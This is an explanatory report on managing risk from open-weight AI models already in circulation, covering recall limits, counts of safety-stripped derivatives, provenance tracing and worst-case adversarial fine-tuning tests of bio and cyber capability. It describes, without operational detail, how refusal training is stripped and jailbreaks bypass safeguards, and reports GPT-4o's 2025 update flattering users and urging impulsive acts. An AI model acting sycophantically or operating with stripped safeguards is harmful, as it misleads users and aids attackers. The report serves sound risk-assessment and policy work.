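# Managing the risk from AI models that have already been released

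## What cannot be undone once a model is released

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The model learns these weights from many examples during training, and they determine how it responds to what a user types. Anyone who has the file and a computer powerful enough to run it can use the model and change it.

A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and users reach it through an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides access more finely into seven levels, from models nobody outside the company can use to models published with their training data and code and no limits on use. It also distinguishes open-weight models from open-source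 ones. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licence terms and without their training code, so strictly speaking they are only open-weight. The licence hardly matters for recall, because the developer cannot take back a downloaded copy under any terms.

The released stock consists of all models now in circulation beyond their makers' control, including altered copies. Much of the public argument about open weights concerns whether companies should publish their next model, but the released stock will remain whatever they decide.

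### How people alter a downloaded model

The most familiar alteration is fine-tuning, or further training on a comparatively small set of new examples, such as text in a language that was scarce in the original training data. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, lists three other techniques that need no new data. Quantization stores each weight less precisely to shrink the file, pruning removes some of the weights, and merging combines several models into one. A model made in any of these ways is called a derivative. Making one typically takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to widen.

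Copying a released model takes far less time and hardware than training it. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 240 years for a single chip. The finished model has 116.8 billion weights, most of them quantized to 4.25 bits each. The file is 60.8 GiB, which fits on one 80-gigabyte chip and takes about an hour and a half to download at 100 megabits a second. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs in as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

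### What a developer gives up

The most obvious loss with an open-weight model is the ability to withdraw it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a closed model, from ChatGPT in February 2026 by no longer offering it there. The developer of an open-weight model or Hugging Face, a large public library of models, can take the file down, but people who have already downloaded it can keep it and pass it on. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that, as NTIA points out, was designed so that no single party could control it.

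Developers also lose the ability to patch every copy of a model once they release its weights. When a flaw turns up in a closed model, the developer fixes it on its own servers and every user gets the fix. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) pointed out, cannot ensure that anyone installs it. Someone who finds the flaw useful has good reason not to. Companies that build the model into their own products also inherit its flaws.

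Developers also can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded. The provider of a closed model receives every request and can look for signs of misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that the provider can also check who its customers are. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine or a rented one, so the developer sees none of this. The problem is slightly smaller for large or heavily used models, which are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal demand can reach a third party, but a model that fits on one chip doesn't need a data centre.

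A developer that keeps its model's weights private can ban a user it catches misusing the model. Developers can't ban people who have downloaded the weights, because the weights work without an account. Licences can forbid harmful uses, but NTIA notes that such terms can be hard to enforce. Some developers also prefer few terms. OpenAI, for example, promotes the freedom of the Apache 2.0 licence as a feature on the download page for *gpt-oss-120b*.

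Finally, the developer can't enforce filters outside the model on copies that other people run. Developers of closed models commonly run separate software that inspects requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A developer can publish such filters alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues think can be very valuable, but whoever runs the model can leave them out.

Behaviour trained into the weights remains in every faithful copy of a released model. The most important example is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but a determined user can remove it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of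 recent open-weight models. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so protective techniques can at best make removing them onerous. A model's tamper resistance is the amount of effort this takes, and a derivative that no longer refuses harmful requests is called a safety-stripped model.

Closed models also have weak safeguards. Users get around refusals with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and researchers have removed protections through the fine-tuning services that closed developers sell. But a closed developer that discovers such a method can block it and close the accounts involved, while the publisher of open weights can only warn people.

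### The GPT-4o rollback and gpt-oss

OpenAI faced both situations within four months in 2025. On 24 April it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, and it finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good, but that no evaluation before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

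The fault was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The recall was complete about four days after the update had reached everyone. It could not take back advice that people had already received, but it stopped the fault even for users who had never heard of the problem.

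OpenAI had planned to publish its open-weight model in July 2025, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release to allow more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote in a post that Gizmodo reproduced. His colleague Aidan Clark wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). When gpt-oss-120b came out on 5 August, OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that attackers could retrain it for harm and that the company would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI had therefore tried the attack itself before release, and judged that even the retrained model stayed below its threshold for high biological or cyber risk. According to Casper and colleagues, people now download the model more than three million times a month from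 Hugging Face alone.

The April update is relevant to gpt-oss because OpenAI had several layers of testing and still shipped a fault that it recognised only in live use. This does not imply that gpt-oss has a similar fault, but one of the lessons OpenAI drew was that its evaluations would not catch everything. A developer can recall a closed model, which makes up for some of what testing misses, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, so any fault the tests miss stays in circulation.

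### The benefits of open weights

Some users also want models to remain available permanently. OpenAI (2026) reports that it withdrew GPT-4o around the launch of GPT-5, brought it back after some paying subscribers asked for more time and said they preferred its warmth, and then retired it from ChatGPT when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Although OpenAI responded to users' requests once, it always controlled whether the model stayed available. One of the real benefits of open weights, according to AISI, is that no provider can change or discontinue a model people have come to depend on.

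Open-weight models can also help protect privacy, because a hospital or a bank can run one on its own machines without sending records to anyone. OpenAI made this case for gpt-oss in global health, where privacy and cost are both important. It reported that the larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o3, one of its best closed models at the time, on HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations.

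Open weights also let outsiders study a model directly. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model close to the best of its day, made independent safety research on such systems possible. Some of AISI's own transparency research also needs access to weights. When more people examine a model, someone is more likely to find its flaws, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this isn't guaranteed.

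Open-weight models can be much cheaper to use than closed ones. AISI compared costs on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, cost $12.50 a task, against $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The gap was narrower for GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, which cost $6.12 a task against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. These are advertised prices, and what a user pays depends on who hosts the model.

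Finally, open weights spread power over the technology more widely. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so without published weights most of the world could use AI only on terms that a few companies set. Open weights let people with far less money adapt a strong model to a minority language or to a local medical or legal task. This argument has a limit, since training a strong open-weight model is expensive too, and the companies that do it may stop publishing, though they cannot take back the weights they have already published.

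The benefits of open-weight models are hard to separate from the risks because both can come from the same properties. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of these models: broader access, easier customization, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, no way to rescind access, and no way to monitor use. Running a model locally, for example, keeps a patient's records private but also hides a criminal's requests.

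### Stock and inflow

Models that have already been released call for different policies from those that have yet to enter circulation. The latter include new open-weight models, new derivatives, and potentially stolen weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025. NTIA observed that any restriction on publishing weights works best on models that are not yet widely available. Even a strict rule about future releases does not affect models already released. NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study released models, so the evidence for holding a model back may arrive only after its release.

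Language models are the best-known type of released model. They include Llama, gpt-oss, the DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen, and new releases keep getting more capable. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks that AISI had tested up to then. Image generators are already being used to do serious harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified versions of open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Released models also include biological design models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences and can propose new sequences with chosen properties. That ability is useful to medical researchers, but it might also help someone trying to make a pathogen or toxin more harmful.

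The stock also contains what people have made from these models. This includes thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and others that researchers have identified as tuned for malicious tasks. It also includes harnesses, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a plan of work. OpenAI supplied basic ones with gpt-oss for browsing the web and running code. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9% without tools and 19.0% with them. The weights were the same both times, so the stock can become more capable even when nobody publishes a new model.

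### How far the comparison with weapons stockpiles holds

The stock of released models can be compared with stockpiles of chemical weapons, the only class of weapons of mass destruction whose declared stockpiles governments have eliminated under international inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, the United States declared nearly 30,000 metric tons and Russia roughly 40,000, according to *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023). The American weapons were held at nine military sites. Destroying them took 26 years and two deadline extensions, ending in July 2023. By then the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 metric tonnes in total, a figure given to the nearest ten kilograms (OPCW, 2023).

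That count covered only what governments had declared. Syria named 26 locations when it joined in 2013. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets elsewhere in the country (Associated Press, 2026), and some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack (UN Geneva, 2026). So an inventory can miss even a physical stockpile. Once inspectors had found the Syrian weapons, though, the ordinary procedure worked, and L'Orient Today reports that the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

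Destroying a bomb leaves one fewer bomb, but deleting a copy of a model leaves the capability intact as long as one other copy survives, because that copy can replace all the rest within hours and at almost no cost. No one can make a full inventory of the copies, since one can exist on a private disk without anyone else knowing. Guarding them fails for the same reason, because they are not confined to a few known sites.

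Released models also differ from chemical weapons in their use. A nerve-agent rocket has no peaceful purpose, so the public loses only the money spent on destroying it. Most people who download a model want it for ordinary work, although nobody knows the exact share because use isn't monitored. Even if an authority could erase every copy, it would take a tool away from hospitals, researchers and small firms as well as from criminals.

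Published weights are better compared to the knowledge of how to make chemical weapons, which remained after the weapons were destroyed. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, acquiring and keeping the weapons, and has never depended on eliminating that knowledge. After the last declared munition was destroyed, the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said that preventing the weapons' re-emergence would remain a priority.

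## Counting the models and copies in circulation

Researchers can count some released models and their copies, though nobody can list every copy of every model. Even a partial count shows which models people build on and how quickly altered versions appear. To make one, researchers choose a unit to count, collect everything that seems to match it, remove duplicates by finding out which models descend from which, and then state what the count misses.

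### Choosing the unit

The count can change enormously depending on whether the unit is a model family, a model or a derivative. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is one family. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, count 66 models in its Qwen3 generation alone. People have published 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models on Hugging Face, according to the library's figures, quoted by Constellation Research. Each derivative has its own repository, a page that holds one model's files.

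Counting model families shows where the capabilities of released models come from. Counting repositories shows what anyone can download today, and counting running servers shows where some of the models are in use. Researchers can also count applications, which are finished programs that contain a released model. None of these methods counts copies, since one repository can supply a million downloads and one server can hold twenty models.

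### What the public libraries hold

Most counts start with Hugging Face because so many models pass through it. Its public model repositories grew from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August, an increase of more than 2,000 a day, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026). The total is a poor measure of danger because it includes every kind of model. Of the 1.86 million models studied in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), the most downloaded was one that detects explicit images.

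People use only a small part of this collection. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Of the 1.88 million models then on the site, the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, and just 2,875 models accounted for about half. Testing a few thousand models would therefore cover a large share of ordinary use. It would be less reliable for covering misuse, because a criminal doesn't need to pick a popular model.

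Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files as a download, and much of this traffic is automatic. For example, whenever the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, test new code, the program fetches one small, old model that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues reduce the problem by counting at most one download per user per day.

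Download counts can also understate the number of users. A company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Cloud providers keep their own copies, and some people download from other libraries, such as the Chinese site ModelScope. So gpt-oss-120b, with its three million monthly downloads, could have fewer or more than three million users.

When measuring popularity, Longpre and colleagues often ignore downloads of models more than a year old, because automatic traffic dominates them. That makes sense for studying market share, but a count of the models in circulation needs to include old ones too. The download history also omits models that were no longer public when the researchers collected it, even though people may still hold copies.

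Many downloads no longer come from the original developer. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that repackage other people's models, usually to make them run on cheaper hardware, had become a distinct group of intermediaries between developers and users. Three of them supplied over 22% of downloads of recent models. A developer that counts only downloads from its own page therefore underestimates how far its model has spread.

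### Safety-stripped models and their repackaged copies

The same division of labour exists among people who remove safeguards. The most detailed count of their work is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific publishers had posted. It found 17,727 candidate repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026, then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them.

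GPT-5 rejected about 30% of the candidates as false matches. The remaining 12,360 repositories consisted of 3,471 original safety-stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies (about 2.4 per original), 547 merges and 178 malicious datasets.

The number of copies per original varies widely around that average. One publisher's 192 originals led to roughly 1,800 compressed copies, or more than nine each. Without that publisher, the average falls to about 1.9. The average is also based on repositories, so it doesn't show how many people hold a copy.

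10a Labs separates producers, who remove models' safeguards, from redistributors, who convert the altered models into formats that run on ordinary computers. It found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Most producers (61%) published a single model. Redistribution is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. Redistributors work from public repositories, in some cases by request, and 10a Labs saw no sign that they coordinate with the producers. A model can therefore spread without further effort from the person who altered it, and deleting the original does not remove the copies.

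The count goes out of date quickly. Producers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when someone released a tool that automated most of the work. Over the next four and a half months, producers published about 338 a month. An inventory from the summer of 2025 would have missed nearly half of what 10a Labs found by March 2026.

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for applications. From 44,705 candidates it identified 1,643 that use, recommend or default to a safety-stripped model. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

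The malicious class behind the 25% figure is broad. It covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Programs are classified by their apparent purpose, so the figure doesn't measure how many have been used to harm someone. The applications show that convenience matters more than the number of models available. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, months before the surge in safety-stripped models, as it became easier to install such models with a single command. One family of safety-stripped models powers 30% of the applications.

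The study's main weakness is that GPT-5 did all the sorting in a single pass. No person checked a sample, so nobody knows how many repositories GPT-5 misclassified or how many the search missed. The study also covers only Hugging Face and public GitHub pages. 10a Labs cites two other research groups, which identified 8,608 and 11,000 safety-stripped models. Both figures lie between its own counts of 3,471 originals and 12,360 repositories, so at least some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a separate model.

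### Establishing which models are related

Removing duplicates requires knowing where each model came from. The simplest evidence is the uploader's own declaration, since Hugging Face lets people tag a derivative with its parent's name and the type of alteration. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to draw family trees. One IBM language model had 146 derivatives over five generations, and some other lines ran to nearly 40 generations.

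Tags are easy to collect, but they are voluntary. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for checking model ancestry, describes the record of which models were fine-tuned from which as "almost entirely on the honor system". It cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face name no parent. Some of those were trained from scratch and have no parent to name, but the gap is still large. In a survey, *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that only 27.9% of people who publish models, and 31.4% of those who build them into software, had been able to trace the lineage of models they wanted to reuse. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the tag blank or enter a false one.

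Comparing weights can show whether one model derives from another, even if the uploader is dishonest about its origin. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative stays numerically much closer to its parent than to models trained separately. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) used properties of the weights to reconstruct a family graph of more than 500 models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposed extending this kind of map to every model in the public libraries.

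Merged models are harder to trace because they have several parents. If a merge is 70% model A and 30% model B, a weight that is *a* in model A and *b* in model B will be 0.7*a* + 0.3*b* in the merge. An investigator who has all three models but not the recipe can take a sample of the weights and find the two percentages that fit them best. *modelDNA* does this with small samples, and its results have been tested against merges whose makers published the recipe.

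Weight comparison fails when no weights pass from one model to the next. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an old one, so the new model can inherit abilities without having similar weights. Casper and colleagues say that a determined person can also disguise a model's origin, and that mapping a whole library would take millions of comparisons while thousands of new models may arrive each day. Weight comparison also requires the model's files, so it can't identify a model on a server that returns only text.

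A developer could instead plant a hidden mark, or watermark, in the weights before release. Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning, all of which are common changes to released models. Watermarking also doesn't help with models that developers have already published without a mark.

Behavioural fingerprints identify a model by how it responds. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 250 fixed prompts to 32 models whose ancestry was known. For each prompt, they recorded the 20 words or word fragments that each model, near the end of its internal calculation, ranked as most likely to come next. To compare two models on a prompt, they divided the number of entries the two lists shared by the number of distinct entries across both. Two lists of 20 that share 10 entries contain 30 distinct entries,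 so they score 10/30, or 0.33. The similarity of two models is the average of these scores over all the prompts.

Models with no known relationship had an average similarity score of 0.22, and fine-tuned models scored 0.39 against their parent models. But models that shared training data and no weights scored 0.48. A high score can therefore mean that one model was derived from the other, that both came from the same parent, or only that they shared training data.

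Wu and colleagues also used the method to look for the parents of five derivatives, with 33 candidates for each. The true parent ranked first once and second, behind a close relative, in the other four cases. When the researchers removed the true parent from the list, another model from the same developer ranked first every time, so a good match doesn't prove that the parent is among the candidates.

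The method does better with compressed copies, which are the most common duplicates in the 10a Labs count. A model quantized to 8 bits scored 0.92 against its original. At 4 bits the score was 0.82 to 0.85, barely above the 0.81 for the most similar pair of different models. Since 4-bit copies are very common, an investigator would also want other evidence.

Other work on fingerprints gives similar reasons for caution. *Stemma* (2026) warns that results from tests based on particular responses can shift when someone changes the prompt, the setup or the model, and tries to avoid this by sorting responses into a fixed set of choices. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that most existing tests use rule-of-thumb thresholds or name the most similar candidate, without any statistical guarantee. In a public library of 2.96 million models, even a test that wrongly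 matches one unrelated model in a thousand would produce nearly 3,000 false relatives for a single model.

The sensible approach is to use declared tags to identify possible relationships between models, check these against the weights where the files are available, and reserve behavioural tests for models that can only be queried. Some cases will remain unclear, so a careful inventory gives the number of models as a range. The upper end counts every repository as a separate model, and the lower end counts repositories that probably share an origin as one model.

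### Counting servers on the open internet

Some released models are visible because people run them on servers that anyone can reach. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. It normally accepts connections only from that computer, but changing one setting can open it to the internet, and it has no built-in password check. Researchers can then find the server and request a list of its models.

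SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day scan that the security researchers ran with Censys, a company that maps the internet. The scan found 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries. Hosts that appeared more than 100 times made up 13% of the total but produced nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations, while 36% of hosts appeared only once.

The models were much less varied than the hosts. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the top three, in that order, whether SentinelLABS counted observations, hosts or days online. This suggests that testing a few families would cover much of what people run. About 48% of the hosts advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code, so a list of models alone would understate what these systems can do.

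The figure of 175,108 is not the number of servers online at one time. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned for exposed Ollama servers every day for a year, except for three days when collection failed. They found 152,137 different addresses in total but 13,254 on an average day. The median address appeared on five days, and 26.4% appeared on just one. About 770 addresses, roughly 6% of those online, arrived each day, and a similar number left.

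One computer may also appear in the total several times, because a rented server or a home connection can get a new address. The scan misses servers that are behind firewalls, have newer IPv6 addresses, or use a non-standard port, and it leaves out every other program for running models. An exposed server is usually a sign of a careless owner, but the count doesn't show whether strangers misuse it.

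### Estimating how many servers a scan missed

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they have not seen. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. The proportion of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the population they caught the first time.

The same reasoning can be applied to servers, here with invented numbers. Suppose one scan finds 20,000 hosts, another finds 25,000, and 10,000 hosts appear in both. The second scan found half of the hosts that the first had found, so it presumably found half of all hosts. If 25,000 is half, the total is 50,000. As a formula, the estimate is the first count times the second count, divided by the overlap:

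20,000 × 25,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50,000

The two scans together saw 35,000 different hosts, so the estimate implies that 15,000 more escaped both.

This works only if the population stays the same between the scans, and exposed servers come and go. Suppose half of the 20,000 hosts in the first scan went offline before the second, which then found the other 10,000 and 15,000 new ones, missing none. Only 25,000 hosts would be online, but the formula would give 50,000. Given the turnover that Xu and colleagues measured, that many hosts could plausibly go offline between scans a month or two apart. Address changes make the error worse, because a machine with a new address looks like one departure and one arrival.

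The method also assumes that every host is equally easy to find. Suppose 8,000 hosts are always on, so both scans find them, and another 40,000 are on so rarely that each scan finds only a tenth of them. Each scan then finds 12,000 hosts. The overlap is 8,400, made up of all the always-on hosts and about 400 of the others. The formula gives roughly 17,000, but the true number is 48,000. Short-lived hosts can therefore make the estimate too high if they disappear between scans, or too low if both scans miss them.

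Two teams could reduce these errors by scanning independently on the same day and estimating long-lived and short-lived hosts separately. More complex versions of the method allow for hosts appearing and disappearing, but they need many repeated scans with a record of each host. Xu and colleagues have such a record but publish only totals, to protect the servers' owners, so outsiders can't check how far it overlaps with another scan.

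### Copies that leave no trace

Statistical corrections cannot reveal copies that a scan cannot detect. A model on a disconnected laptop does not respond to requests, and if its owner got it from a friend on a memory stick, it will not appear in download records either. The same is true of copies on private company networks and in file-sharing systems that keep no central log.

Unpublished derivatives matter more for judging danger than the number of hidden copies, because any copy of a model can replace the others. If someone fine-tunes a public model for a harmful purpose and keeps the result private, they add a new capability, but an inventory would list only the harmless-looking original.

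## Testing what a released model can do in hostile hands

Testers have to measure directly how much harm someone could do with the models in circulation, because an inventory only lists them. They have to test something close to what an attacker would use. Worst-case testing measures what a model can do after a capable adversary has adapted it for harm.

### Why the shipped version is the wrong thing to test

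Developers of open-weight models have often estimated potential harm by checking how many unsafe requests the model refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that such checks cover only the released version, which a determined attacker can change. The released version of gpt-oss-120b scored about zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored above 20%, their estimate for human experts.

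Refusal tests can mislead even when nobody alters the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of them. But it refused none of ten tasks that had no overtly malicious framing and required it to develop exploits, programs that use a software flaw to gain some control over the software.

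Further training can also add abilities that the shipped model lacks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model of 700 billion weights, and the company attributes all the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing, more than double its predecessor's score. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The June tests of GLM-5.2 therefore showed far less ability than its base model could reach with further training. Few attackers could match Z.ai's skill or computing budget, though, so the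 result of a worst-case test depends heavily on which attacker the testers assume.

### The steps of a worst-case test

Testers begin by choosing what kind of attacker to imitate and a budget. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing the attacker by technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. It recommends setting this profile before the test, much as medical researchers publish their plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer could decide after seeing the results that only a weak attacker was realistic.

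Next they adapt the model as that attacker would, training it first to stop refusing and then further in the field of concern. They need more than one attempt because the outcome depends on the training data and settings. Casper and colleagues note that pruning, merging and quantization can also weaken safeguards, yet most research on tamper resistance has covered only fine-tuning. They add that even a model that withstands thousands of steps of hostile training may delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them only tens of dollars.

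The adapted model then needs a good harness. For a cyber test, this might include a command line, web access and a way to keep notes during a long task. The testers also decide how many attempts the model gets and how much text it can process in each.

A model's score means little until testers compare it with what an attacker could already use, including other open-weight models and closed models whose safeguards people can get around. Ideally, testers adapt every model in the same way and give it the same tools. Scores from human experts also help, because two models can score the same while both fall far below a professional.

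Finally, the testers report how uncertain the result is and which errors probably made it too low or too high. A high score is good evidence that a model is dangerous, but a low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. In those tests, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it. They simulated the attacker using OpenAI's own training system for reasoning models.

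Their anti-refusal training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing the model's general ability. They then used public and internal biology questions to train gpt-oss to search the web while it worked. They added practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols, the skill where early versions trailed human experts most. They tested the model on four sets of questions. For the one new set, experts wrote out 52 protocols that they had used in the laboratory and that nobody could find online, and 12 scientists with PhDs supplied human scores for comparison.

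The researchers compared the adapted model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. The adapted model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four sets and lower on the rest. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight rival with web access. The adapted model still fell short of the experts at debugging protocols.

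Training helped much less with hacking. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weakened program to find a hidden piece of text. On harder, professional-level puzzles kept out of the training, the improvement was within the margin of error, and o3 remained ahead. On five simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed completely without hints. The adapted model's failures came mostly from managing its time poorly, struggling with its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

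OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group judged that the adapted model stayed below the company's "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The study could measure this only indirectly, because it scored written answers rather than laboratory work.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but retrained only gpt-oss. They acknowledge that this understates what the other three could do at worst. Retraining only gpt-oss makes it look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the conclusion that releasing it added little risk. But the comparison doesn't establish the worst case for the other three models, which were already in circulation.

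In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for making the decision without outside oversight and for using a standard that shifts over time. Wallace and colleagues recognise the second problem. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly better than the last one released, open-weight models could gradually reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out. They therefore recommend judging a model's absolute capability as well.

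### What newer models have overtaken

The study's ranking soon went out of date, though not on every test. In December 2025, CAISI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the month before. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on real flaws in web applications, while gpt-oss scored 42.2%. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, gpt-oss was still ahead, 49.5% to 40.0%.

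The change in absolute ability matters more. In August 2025, no model in OpenAI's study could complete the study's simulated network attacks unaided. Less than a year later, an open-weight developer's model completed a much longer simulated attack.

The study's finding that specialised training barely improves hacking also looks less certain. OpenAI's extra training gained a few points at most, whereas Z.ai more than doubled its model's ExploitBench score without changing the base model. Z.ai may have spent far more than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and its model was already stronger. Still, one team's small gain in 2025 is weak evidence that such training can't achieve much more.

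### The simulated network attack

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, and published their assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the agencies could run only some of their cyber tests, and they report no attempt to retrain it. The results therefore describe the shipped model with tools rather than the worst case.

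The main test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers in four sub-networks. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones. The agencies estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 made ten attempts and could use up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) in each.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best US models averaged 28.5. As TechInformed points out, these averages don't measure what percentage of an attack a model can carry out, because later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3 completed the whole chain in one of its ten attempts, which raised its average. The other nine averaged only about step 15. Four closed models had completed the chain in earlier tests, the best two in six and seven attempts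 out of ten.

The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

For the second test, the agencies used ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. According to CAISI, the model can earn up to 16 marks per flaw, depending on how powerful an exploit it builds. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

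*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of cyberattack ability, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24% but behind the top US models, which averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3's score came entirely from partial progress, as it never achieved arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The leading models did so on an average of 20. The testing agencies had switched off the US models' external safeguards, so the results measure the models' ability, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

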